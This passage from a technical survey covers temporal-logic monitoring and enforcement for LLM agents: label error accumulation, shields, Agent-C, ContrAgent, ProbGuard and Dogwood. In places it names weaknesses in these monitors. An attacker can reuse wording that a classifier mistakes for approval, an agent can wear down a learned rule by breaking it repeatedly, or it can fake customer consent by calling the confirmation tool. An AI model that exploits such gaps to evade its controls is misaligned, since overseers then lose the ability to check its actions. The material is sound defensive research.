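Alamdari and colleagues tested this division of labour with a system called TRAC, in which a language model labels the events and a temporal-logic monitor checks their order. TRAC detected violations more accurately than language models that judged compliance without a monitor. Even with a small model as the labeller, it matched or exceeded frontier models used as judges. In controlled experiments, the language models' temporal reasoning became less accurate as the distance between events and the number of rules and propositions grew. This may explain TRAC's advantage, since a monitor's record of an approval stays accurate however many events follow.

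These results support using a monitor for the temporal part of the task. They do not show that the labels are accurate enough for a particular rule, because a system can be more accurate than a language-model judge and still make many mistakes.

Some rules mix labels that are easy to assign with ones that are hard. One of Alamdari and colleagues' examples requires a customer-service agent to greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before continuing. Ordinary code can check the number against a list, but deciding whether the greeting was warm takes judgement. It is better to keep these as two propositions, so that an error about warmth doesn't affect the check on the number.

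### How errors add up in a window

Suppose a classifier labels 1% of non-approval events as approvals. The rule pay → O≤49 approve checks for an approval among 50 events: the payment and the 49 events before it. If none of them is an approval and the errors are independent, the classifier gets all 50 right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. In the other 39.5% of cases, it labels at least one event as an approval, so the monitor accepts the payment.

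| Events in the window | Chance of a false "approved" with 1% errors per event | Error rate per event that would keep this chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.005% |

To show with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-positive rate is at most 0.02%, a team would need to test it on about 15,000 independent events that are not approvals and find no errors.

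When a rule requires a quiet period before a payment, the same errors block harmless payments. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of clean events as untrusted, the rule pay → H≤49 ¬untrusted rejects 39.5% of the payments it should accept.

Missed approvals don't accumulate in this way. If the window contains one real approval and the classifier misses 5% of approvals, the rule wrongly rejects about 5% of such payments, whatever the window's length. (False approvals elsewhere in the window would make this figure slightly lower.)

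The 39.5% figure depends on the errors being independent. With an average error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false approval in 50 events can be anywhere from 1%, if the classifier gets either all 50 events wrong or none of them, to 50%, if no window contains more than one error. If the errors come in blocks of ten, and each block is entirely wrong with probability 1%, a window of 50 events overlaps five or six blocks, so the chance is about 5% or 6%.

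A false "once" is therefore less common when errors occur together, but the failures cluster in particular runs. If the classifier misreads one supplier's standard email footer as an approval, every run with that supplier's emails is affected. An attacker who discovers such a wording can use it every time. The average error rate on ordinary messages is then a poor measure of the company's risk.

A rule can be much less safe when perception errors are related than when they are independent. For example, a warehouse robot might have to slow down if its vision system detected a person in any of the last three camera frames. If the system misses a visible person in 5% of frames and the errors are independent, it will miss the person in all three frames only once in 8,000 cases. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if poor light hides the person in one frame, it probably hides them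 in the next two. At worst, the system misses the person in all three frames 5% of the time.

Some proposals use probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) converts an agent's raw inputs and outputs into formal events and aims to estimate the probability of failure. Ferrando suggests using a language model's confidence scores in a statistical monitor. Probabilities retain information that a yes-or-no label discards, but related errors remain a problem. If each of 50 events has a 1% probability of being an approval, the probability that at least one is an approval lies between 1% and 50%. Narrowing that range requires information about how the events are related.

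### How long an error lasts

A wrong label can affect the monitor's verdict only while it is inside the window. With O≤49, a false approval can affect the verdict at the event where it occurs and at the next 49 events.

An error in an unbounded since-clause can last much longer. If the classifier misses a revocation, the effect on R2 is the same as if nobody had recorded it. The error lasts until the classifier recognises another revocation or a new approval makes the permission valid again. As before, a window such as S≤49 limits how long the error can last.

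False approvals also accumulate in a since-clause. Suppose the classifier correctly recognises a revocation and 300 events follow with no real approvals or revocations. With independent errors at 1% per event, the probability that R2 wrongly treats the payment as permitted rises to about 95%. With the 50-event window, it is still 39.5%.

A false revocation is less dangerous than a missed one, because it blocks payments and someone is likely to complain, while a missed revocation lets payments through and may go unnoticed for months. If the company has an approval system, the safest solution is to look up the current permission there at each payment. The monitor then doesn't depend on having labelled every earlier approval and revocation correctly.

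### Margins for numeric readings

Turning a sensor reading into a yes-or-no label hides how close the reading was to the threshold. Distances of 2.01 m and 20 m both satisfy "at least 2 m away", but a small measurement error could reverse only the first result.

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps this information. Its basic formulas are inequalities over numeric signals, and each formula has both a truth value and a robustness, which is the margin by which the formula holds or fails. A positive robustness means the formula holds, and a negative one means it fails.

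| Formula | Robustness at the current event |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| ¬A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A ∧ B | the smaller of the two values |
| A ∨ B | the larger of the two values |
| H≤k A | the smallest value of A in the window |
| O≤k A | the largest value of A in the window |

"Historically" uses the minimum because one bad sample is enough to break the rule. "Always" does the same over future samples.

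Suppose the warehouse robot measures its distance to the nearest person every half second. Its rule is H≤4 (distance ≥ 2 m).

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in metres | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Margin in metres | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

At sample 5, the rule has a robustness of 0.4 m, which comes from the reading at sample 3. If every reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance, the true robustness is at least 0.3 m. The same reasoning applies to nested formulas, because changing every input by at most 0.1 m changes a minimum or maximum by at most 0.1 m, and reversing a sign doesn't change the size of an error. A formula that multiplies a reading by 10 also multiplies its error by 10.

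The robot and the person may also get closer between samples. If their distance changes by at most 1 m per second, it can fall at most 0.25 m below the lower of two neighbouring samples taken half a second apart. Allowing for measurement error as well, the true distance between samples 1 and 5 is at least 2.4 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 2.05 m. The rule still holds narrowly, but the calculation no longer applies if someone runs towards the robot, because the distance can then change by more than 1 m per second.

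A positive margin protects only against errors smaller than the margin. Suppose a second person was standing 1.5 m away at sample 3 and the vision system did not detect them. The distance to the nearest detected person is still 2.4 m, so the monitor reports a robustness of 0.4 m when the true value is −0.5 m. A more precise distance sensor would not help, because the error comes from the missed detection.

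A wrong category can have an even larger effect. Kekatos and colleagues simulate an agent that chooses landing zones at least 4 km from a threat. One zone is only 2.5 km away but counts as safe because the only route to the threat crosses masking terrain, which their rule excludes. The zone's margin would be −1.5 km by distance alone, but it becomes infinite because the rule treats the distance as infinite when no permitted route exists. This margin offers no protection if the map has labelled the terrain wrongly.

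Margins in different units are also hard to combine. If a rule requires both a distance of at least 2 m and a temperature below 60°C, a robustness of 0.4 could mean 0.4 metres or 0.4 degrees. Dividing each margin by the expected error of its sensor makes the values comparable.

### What a monitor knows after losing an event

A monitor that receives only part of the trace should report only verdicts that the missing part could not change. In Bollig's account, the same test for a definite verdict applies to missing events and future ones. If the rule holds on some runs consistent with the observations and fails on others, the only sound verdict is "undecided".

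The next table applies this to the eight-event trace. In each row, the monitor detects that one event is missing but cannot determine what it was.

| Missing event | Payment | R1: recent approval | R2: approved and not revoked | R3: no recent untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at 3 | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 5 | at 6 | undecided | undecided | violated |
| 2 | at 6 | violated | undecided | violated |
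| 2 | at 8 | violated | violated | satisfied |

In the top row, the approval at event 1 satisfies R1 whatever happened at event 2. R2 is undecided because event 2 might have been a revocation, and R3 is undecided because event 2 might have been untrusted text. More generally, one visible approval can prove "once", but proving "historically" requires seeing every event in the window.

The windowed rules, R1 and R3, recover from the loss without intervention because event 2 has left their windows by event 6. R2 stays undecided until there is a visible approval or revocation, such as the revocation at event 7.

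A monitor can handle such gaps by storing "unknown" as a third value. "Unknown or true" is true, "unknown and false" is false, and a negated unknown stays unknown. This method is sound, but it can return "unknown" for a formula whose value is certain, such as O≤5 pay ∨ ¬O≤5 pay, which is always true. A classifier can also return "unknown" for a message when its confidence is low, instead of true or false.

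All this assumes that the monitor has detected the gap. Consecutive event numbers make most gaps easy to find, but they don't help when an event was never recorded. If event 7 disappears without leaving a gap in the numbering, the monitor for R2 accepts the payment that follows as if the record were complete. In a workflow with several agents, an event may also be missing only because its record has not yet reached the agent that must decide.

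Treating a proposition as false when information is missing is risky. Kekatos and colleagues make a spatial proposition false if its object has no location, so that a record that does not exist yet never counts as being in the wrong place. This is sensible for records that don't exist, but less so for records that exist somewhere unknown. A patient record with no known location would pass a rule against copies in forbidden places and fail a rule that requires a copy in a medical store, although the evidence supports neither verdict.

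### Inferring an event that nobody recorded

Some events never appear in the log but have visible consequences. A system is diagnosable for such an event if, whenever it happens, an observer eventually knows that it has happened. In Bollig's notation, the requirement is

G(φ → F K P φ).

Here φ is the hidden event, G means "always", F "eventually", K "the observer knows" and P "at some time up to now".

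In the earlier example, a manager revokes an approval by telephone and nobody records it. Whether the monitor can detect this depends on what appears in the log afterwards. Three possibilities correspond to systems in Bollig's examples.

If the approval system always changes the permission's status two events after a revocation, and for no other reason, the revocation is diagnosable with a delay of two events. The delay affects R2 even though R2 refers only to the past. When a payment occurs, the manager may have revoked the approval at that event or the one before, without the status showing it yet. If the permission otherwise looks valid, the monitor has to report "undecided" and wait for two more events.

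If the telephone call leaves no trace, the revocation is not diagnosable, and the monitor cannot decide R2 for any payment under a standing approval, however long it waits. Changing the formula cannot help, so the company has to start recording the calls.

The third possibility is that only the call produces an empty log entry. The monitor can then detect the revocation immediately, because it can tell an empty entry from an idle event. But if someone deletes empty entries from the log, the monitor can no longer detect the revocation. A program that discards events that seem useless can therefore remove evidence that a rule depends on.

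Checking diagnosability requires a model of the system. A company has no such model of the agent, but it can often model the approval and payment software around the agent, because that software is designed to follow fixed steps. If the model omits a reason the permission's status can change, the company can't conclude from a status change that someone revoked the approval.

Other important facts are hidden inside the language model. Ferrando notes that a monitor cannot access the model's full reasoning state, only its outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities. The log therefore provides no reliable source for a proposition such as "the agent chose this supplier because of the email".

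## Acting on a verdict: alarm, block, replace or predict

The guarantees a company can make depend on when the monitor's verdict arrives and which events the company's software controls. For example, a rule might require approval before an agent makes a payment. If the monitor checks each tool call before it reaches the bank, a program can act on a "violated" verdict and stop the payment. A monitor that reads the log overnight can detect the violation only after the agent has paid.

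| Response | What it requires | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | The trace | A correct report, usually after the violation |
| Halt the run | A check before each action takes effect | The agent takes no forbidden action, but leaves its duties unfinished |
| Refuse the action | The same check, and an agent that can continue after a refusal | The agent takes no forbidden action, and the run goes on |
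| Replace or add actions | The ability to act in the agent's place | Some duties get done even if the agent neglects them |
| Look ahead | A model of how the environment can respond | The run avoids states from which every continuation breaks a rule |
| Act on a forecast | Past runs or samples that resemble future runs | Fewer violations on average |
| Check the plan | A complete plan before the first action | Every path through the plan keeps the rule |

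Refusing an action is less disruptive than halting, but the designer has to decide whether a refused call counts as an event. Under R3, an agent that reads untrusted text at event 1 may not pay before event 5. If refused calls count, the agent can try to pay at events 2, 3 and 4, then succeed at event 5. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, removes rejected calls from the monitored trace, so repeated attempts don't use up the window, although three harmless calls still would.

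### What an enforcer has to control

The theory of enforcement comes from computer security. Fred Schneider (2000) studied enforcers that follow a run and terminate the system just before its first violation. Such an enforcer has to decide on a finite trace, so it can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, if a company must notify its customers within ten minutes of a data breach, terminating the agent neither sends the notification nor stops the deadline from passing.

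Lujo Bauer and colleagues later considered enforcers, called edit automata, that can also suppress individual events and insert new ones. Suppose a travel agent must book both a flight and a hotel, or neither. An edit automaton can hold back the flight booking until the agent books the hotel, and then send both. This works poorly if the agent needs the flight's confirmed arrival time to choose a hotel, because the flight can't be confirmed while its booking is held back.

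In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić extend this work to rules with data and time windows. They classify events by what the enforcer can do about them. In their example of automatic doors, the enforcer can suppress "open" by keeping a door shut and cause "close" by shutting one, but it can only observe "knock" because it has no control over people knocking. The rule "nobody ever knocks" is therefore unenforceable, even though it is a safety property.

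If A depends only on the past and present, we can test whether the rule "always A" is enforceable by writing down what a violation looks like. The enforcer must be able to prevent every violation at the moment it would occur. It can do this if each violation includes an event it can suppress, or the absence of an event it can cause.

| Rule | A violation at the current event | What the enforcer must be able to do |
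|---|---|---|
| R1 | pay ∧ ¬O≤3 approve | Refuse the payment |
| R2 | pay ∧ ¬(¬revoke S approve) | Refuse the payment |
| R3 | pay ∧ O≤3 untrusted | Refuse the payment |
| R4 | Y Y pay ∧ H≤2 ¬receipt | Produce a receipt |
| Notify within ten minutes | ¬notify S[10min,∞) breach | Send the notification |

A program placed between the agent and the bank can enforce the first three rules just by refusing actions. R4 is not enforceable under Hublet and colleagues' definition, because the receipt comes from the supplier and the enforcer cannot make the supplier respond after letting a payment through. Refusing every payment would satisfy R4, but it would also block runs in which the agent pays and the receipt arrives on time, and the definition requires the enforcer to leave every compliant run possible.

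Hublet and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind is enforceable exactly when it is equivalent to a formula in the required form, where an event under the enforcer's control guards every possible violation. No algorithm can decide for every formula whether such an equivalent exists, so a designer may have to find one by hand. The proof of undecidability requires only one event that the enforcer can observe but not control, and one suppressable event with at least two arguments, such as pay(p, a).

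Their enforcer also acts only when the system produces an event. If a breach occurs at 9:00 and the next event comes at 9:25, the enforcer sends the notification at 9:25. This satisfies the formula in the table, because a notification accompanies the event, but the notification is fifteen minutes late. A timer that produces an event every minute reduces the delay, but if the breach happens 30 seconds after a tick, the enforcer still sends the notification ten and a half minutes after the breach. The company should therefore set the window to nine minutes.

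### Two rules that leave no way out

Rules that are each reasonable can be impossible for an agent to follow together. Suppose a company requires payment within two steps of receiving an invoice (invoice → ◇≤2 pay) and also applies R3, which bars payment at an event with untrusted text and for three steps afterwards. If the agent opens an email that contains both an invoice and untrusted text, it will have to break one of the rules.

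| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | invoice and untrusted text | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Would a payment meet the deadline? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Does R3 allow a payment? | no | no | no | no | yes |

No column has "yes" in both rows. The agent breaks R3 if it pays at event 2 or 3, and misses the deadline if it waits. At event 1, the run can therefore no longer satisfy both rules, although neither has failed yet.

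Monitoring the rules separately hides this. One monitor can raise an alarm only at a payment and the other only at the deadline, so the first alarm comes at event 2 or 3. A monitor for both rules together, using the three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues, reports "violated" at event 1 because every continuation breaks the combined rule. That is still too late, since the email has already arrived. An enforcer that can only refuse payments will keep R3 and miss the deadline, so R3 in effect takes priority even though nobody decided which rule matters more.

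Testing the rule library for contradictions would also miss the problem, because the two rules conflict only after certain histories. An agent that receives a clean invoice can satisfy both.

Extending the deadline to four steps lets the agent pay at event 5, provided it reads no more untrusted text at events 2 to 5. If strangers can put text in front of the agent at any time, they can postpone the payment past any fixed deadline. The company has to either control when the agent reads its mail or allow a payment soon after untrusted text if a manager confirms it.

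### Shields that look ahead

A shield checks the actions that a policy proposes and blocks unsafe ones. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, where an exploring policy may try almost anything. A shield that looks ahead also blocks an action that breaks no rule now but could make a later violation unavoidable. It treats the run as a game between the agent and its environment, which the designer solves before the run begins:

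1. Build a graph of situations. Each one combines the monitor's stored values with the relevant facts about the environment.
2. Mark every situation in which a rule has already failed as losing.
3. When it is the agent's turn, mark the situation as losing if every available action leads to a losing situation.
4. When it is the environment's turn, mark the situation as losing if any possible response leads to a losing one.
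5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more situations change.

During the run, the shield blocks actions that lead to losing situations and permits the rest. With bounded windows and plain propositions, the monitor has finitely many stored values, so the procedure finishes if the environment model is finite too.

Suppose a clean invoice arrives at event 1 and the agent tries to read a stranger's email at event 2. Reading the email would bar payment until event 6, but payment is due by event 3. The shield therefore blocks the agent from reading the email until the invoice is paid. If the agent has not paid before event 3, payment is the only safe action at that event, and a shield that can only block actions cannot ensure that the agent takes it.

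The result depends on the environment model. If invoices can arrive at any moment, one could arrive just after the agent reads untrusted text, and payment would then fall due on the last step of the quiet period. A shield built on this model must therefore forbid the agent from ever reading untrusted text. If the company delivers invoices only when the agent asks for them, the model can include this fact, and the shield can let the agent read its mail between requests. A model that wrongly excludes a possible response will produce a shield that permits dead ends. For a robot, the model must specify how far people and machinery can move in one step.

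MENTOR applies this method to agents that call tools. Anand and colleagues translate a procedural manual into a game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the outcome. The solved game marks a tool call as unsafe if it breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. It also marks calls that advance unfinished duties, which the shield can suggest to the agent. They found that without these suggestions, an agent may keep trying blocked calls and never finish. In their travel example, ending the session is unsafe until a booking has succeeded.

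Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR in eight domains from three benchmarks, where it made small open-weight models more compliant than unshielded proprietary ones. MENTOR's game covers only the choice of tool. A separate solver checks the arguments when the agent makes a call, so the game may not account for dead ends that depend on argument values.

Another response to dead ends is to drop rules. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use a language model to study an agent's past runs and propose temporal rules that exclude unsafe or wasteful actions. When these rules together eliminate every feasible action, the system falls back on a minimal set of hand-written rules and later revises the learned ones. With GPT-4.1 choosing the actions, LogicGuard completed 25% more of 100 household tasks than the same planner without it.

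Gokhale and colleagues also remove a rule once the agent has triggered it more than a fixed number of times. This is a sensible way to correct a bad efficiency rule such as "never make a second pickaxe", but it would be dangerous for a rule about payments, because an agent could remove the rule by repeatedly trying to break it.

### How Agent-C checks a tool call

The enforcement system Agent-C combines refusal with a limited form of looking ahead. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, published it in December 2025. Its rules use five predicates:

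| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to this tool meets a condition |
| Exists | Some call to this tool meets a condition |
| Before | Whenever the agent calls P under a given condition, it has already made a suitable call to Q |
| After | Whenever the agent calls P under a given condition, it later makes a suitable call to Q |
| Seq | The agent calls P and later calls Q |

The conditions can compare arguments, refer to the outputs of earlier calls and query the current state of a tool. For example, before the agent looks up an order, it must have successfully searched for the user by email, and the user returned must own the order. The ownership check uses a read-only function that the tool's developer provides.

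None of the predicates has a time window, and the language cannot refer to the previous step, so R1 cannot be translated directly. A developer could work around this with a function that returns the age of the latest approval, but that would move the window out of the rule and into ordinary code.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C queries the relevant tool state, adds the call to the trace, and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. Z3, an automated solver, then searches for a finite continuation that satisfies all the rules. If one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and prompts the model for another. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver gives no answer, so a solver failure blocks the agent without letting a violation through.

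This check rules out calls that make compliance impossible, but it is weaker than a shield's check. The solver needs to find only one compliant continuation, whereas a shield requires the agent to have a compliant action whatever the environment does. In the invoice example, the solver's check would let the agent open an unread email because the email might be harmless.

To resample a tool call from an open-weight model, Agent-C uses the next-token probabilities, which let it backtrack to the start of the call and generate an alternative from there. With a closed model, it has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. Both gave 100% conformance, but on retail tasks backtracking discarded about 18 output tokens per invocation, compared with 257 for resending the prompt. If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C inserts a call that only records an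 error message, which the model receives on its next turn.

Duties such as "close every file you open" remain pending during the session. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace may end there. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error status. The theorem guaranteeing compliant runs covers only sessions that end normally.

### The Agent-C results

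Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another has to help it. They used 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. They ran each experiment three times, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer.

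Conformance is the share of runs that follow the rules. Utility is the share that both follow the rules and complete the task. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every setting. The table shows conformance without Agent-C, and utility both without and with it.

| Model and measure | Retail | Airline | Retail, adversarial | Airline, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance | 93.0% | 70.0% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
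| GPT-5, conformance | 91.9% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, utility | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5, utility | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% | – | – |

Average conformance across all 199 tasks rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Much of the gain for Claude comes from the adversarial tasks, so a company whose customers rarely try to cheat would see a smaller improvement.

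The paper's abstract also reports that utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives lower figures, from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3%. The lower figures match the results above when each task has equal weight, so they are better to use. Either way, the gain is three to five percentage points. Some of the gain may come from how utility is defined, because a run that completes its task after breaking a rule counts as a failure. If Agent-C prevents the violation and the agent then finishes as before, utility rises without the agent completing more tasks.

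The 100% figure means that the runs conformed to the rules as Kamath and colleagues encoded them. One written policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The encoded condition accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may check this itself, but a refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the formula.

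Some actions require the customer's explicit consent, which the agent records by calling a tool named action_confirmed. An agent can satisfy the rule by calling this tool without asking the customer. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If an order's owner changes between the ownership check and the call, the check no longer applies.

Given the theorem, a correct implementation should reach 100% conformance, so the experiments mainly confirm that the implementation works. The measure of harm is more independent evidence, because Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful sequences of calls for each adversarial task by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out such a sequence in 29.4% of adversarial retail runs without Agent-C and in none with it. But there were only 34 adversarial tasks in total, so seeing no harm is consistent with a true rate of harm of up to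 about 8% on similar tasks.

### AgentSpec and contracts

Each rule in AgentSpec, an earlier system, has a trigger, conditions on the current context and a response, such as rejecting the call. Kamath and colleagues encoded the same policies in AgentSpec and ran it with three sizes of Qwen3. Average conformance across the three was 37.8% with no safeguard, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. AgentSpec sometimes failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights or the requirement for authentication before other actions.

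Agent-C also had higher utility on most tasks, but with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks AgentSpec had the higher utility, at 38.7% against 35.8%. Agent-C was slower, taking 480 seconds per ordinary task compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 for the unrestricted agent. Agent-C's developers wrote the rules for both systems, and people more familiar with AgentSpec might have got better results from it.

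A refusal is more useful if it identifies what went wrong. Xiao and colleagues therefore write each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee from the agent. The assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends invalid data, the report identifies the service as the source of the fault, so an engineer does not waste time looking for one in the agent. An assumption sets the conditions under which the guarantee applies, so it differs from a trigger such as a refund request, which creates a duty within the guarantee.

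When a proposed call breaks a contract, ContrAgent blocks it, redirects it to a safer alternative or refers it to a person. The agent receives a message naming the contract and, where possible, the next step to take. At the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any remaining duties, and the contract fails if the agent still does not fulfil them. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this does not reverse what the tool has already done.

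Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 40 tasks in each of seven domains. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks the system blocked.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
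| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model was as safe as ContrAgent, but it blocked so much permitted work that it would be of little use to a business. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the safety of prompting fell to 45%, while ContrAgent stayed at 98%. ContrAgent reduced success only in healthcare, from 90% to 83%, because the agent did not retry after receiving a message that it could. The paper's first two authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for the implementation, so an independent replication would be valuable.

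### Acting on a forecast

Refusing an action comes too late when the final step towards a violation is outside the agent's control. A shield can intervene earlier but needs a model of everything the environment may do. Predictive monitors instead use samples or past runs, which are easier to obtain but support only probabilistic claims.

Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC, their system for labelling events and checking their order, to estimate whether a violation will occur within the next three steps. The monitor asks the model for several possible continuations and counts how many break a rule. If the share exceeds a threshold, it intervenes in one of three ways:

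- *Resample*: generate five outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Inject*: add a reminder to the prompt, stating in plain language what the rule still requires.
- *Switch*: take the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

They ran each method 40 times in a logistics puzzle and two text-based simulations, one about cooking and one about science experiments. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The best intervention varied, which weakens the result, since a company would have to test all three on its own agent before relying on one.

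The sampling method simulates the agent's next outputs without new input from the environment, so it cannot predict what the next email will contain. A few samples can also miss a serious risk. If one continuation in ten breaks a rule, five independent samples will all comply 59% of the time.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates probabilities from recorded runs instead of sampling the model each time. A domain expert chooses the relevant facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another and uses the frequencies as probabilities. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that change is 16.85%. ProbGuard uses these estimates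 to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when it falls below a threshold.

Such a model is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, so for a rule about time the state must include how much time has passed. If the robot may not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes, the state "stove on, robot outside" is too coarse, because it covers both the first minute and the tenth. For a bounded rule, the monitor's stored age from the window would supply the elapsed time.

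The threshold also needs a time limit or a definite end to the task. With a 0.1% risk per step, the probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 37%, and it approaches zero as the run continues.

In driving simulations, Wang and colleagues report warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before at a stricter threshold. Both figures are maximums, and a typical warning time may be much shorter. For household agents, prompting the agent again when the risk was high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with prompting.

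Given enough recorded runs, ProbGuard provides a statistical bound on how far the learned probabilities may be from the true ones. The bound applies only while the agent behaves as it did in those runs. A model update or an attacker who creates situations missing from the recordings can invalidate it. The interventions also change the agent's behaviour.

Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, makes a weaker assumption about how the system works. It measures the past errors of any program that forecasts a rule's robustness. Suppose a team has 99 calibration runs of the warehouse robot that it did not use to build the forecaster. For each run, the team subtracts the true robustness from the forecast, then sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 0.3 m, the team can subtract 0.3 m from each new forecast to get a lower limit, so a forecast of 0.5 m gives a limit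 of 0.2 m. The true robustness will be at least as high as such a limit with probability 95% or more.

With n calibration runs and a permitted error rate δ, the team uses the result at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 runs, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. The forecaster can be an opaque neural network, and a poor forecaster only makes the correction larger.

The method assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means that their order carries no information. A change of warehouse layout breaks this assumption, as does a robot that starts to slow down in response to the forecasts. The 95% is an average over all runs, so if 5% of shifts are unusually crowded, the limit could be wrong on every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also covers only one forecast per run. A team that makes 50 forecasts during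 a run and wants all of them to be right needs to calibrate on the largest error in each run.

### Checking the plan before the first call

If an agent writes its whole plan in advance, a program can check the rules before any tool runs. CaMeLoT does this for the short programs that the planning model in CaMeL writes. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each program into a finite graph whose nodes are points in the program and whose edges are possible next steps. A model checker then checks whether every path satisfies the rules.

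One of CaMeLoT's examples is a security agent that may disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident-response team's approval. A run-time monitor would block an unapproved disconnection, but perhaps only after a long and resource-intensive analysis. CaMeLoT finds the missing step before the analysis begins. The model checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT converts it into plain language so that the planning model can repair the program. This repeats until the plan passes or reaches the repair limit.

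This approach can also check obligations with no deadline. "Every ticket that the agent opens is eventually closed" is a liveness property, so a monitor can never report a violation while the run continues. Because a plan has an end, the model checker finds any path through it that opens a ticket and finishes without closing it.

Loops complicate this because CaMeLoT does not calculate how often a loop will run. At each pass, it treats both continuing and stopping as possible. This keeps the graph finite and includes every real execution, but it also adds executions that cannot happen. Unless the model checker assumes that loops end, a plan that closes the ticket after a loop may fail the check because the graph contains a path that never leaves the loop. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that their abstraction will reject some safe plans.

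A plan that passes can still fail when it is carried out, for example if the ticketing service is down when the agent tries to close the ticket. CaMeL therefore continues to check concrete values during the run, and a company that needs to know whether the ticket was closed still has to read the tool's result. An ordinary agent chooses each call after reading the previous result, so it has no complete plan for CaMeLoT to check.

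## Running the monitor: clocks, sessions and parallel actions

When an agent has no complete plan to check in advance, a monitor has to check the rules during the run. The monitor's guarantees then depend on details that aren't in the formula, such as which events reach the monitor and how long it keeps them.

Dogwood, a language for rules about agents' actions, is a good example because its documentation describes many of these details. AWS released it as open source in August 2026 and supports it in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. In AgentCore, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the company's policies and refuses any call they do not allow.

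### Dogwood's operators

Dogwood extends Cedar, an older AWS language for access rules. Cedar evaluates each request by itself, while a Dogwood policy can also include conditions on earlier events. AWS's main documentation page, *Temporal policies*, describes four operators.

| Dogwood operator | Meaning | Notation used so far |
|---|---|---|
| formerly within 1h A | A matched an event in the last hour | O[0,1h] A |
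| A since within 1h B | B matched an event in the last hour, and A has held since | A S[0,1h] B |
| count | The number of matching events in a window | aggregation |
| sum | The total of one field over those events | aggregation |

According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's temporal conditions are based on a subset of MFOTL, the temporal logic with data and time windows. "Since" is a basic MFOTL operator. "Formerly" and Dogwood's ready-made forms for counts and sums within a window are abbreviations for formulas in that subset. The interpreter evaluates the temporal condition, then passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request.

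The documentation gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved the sale within the previous hour. Without the parts that identify the gateway, and with the fields reordered, the condition is:

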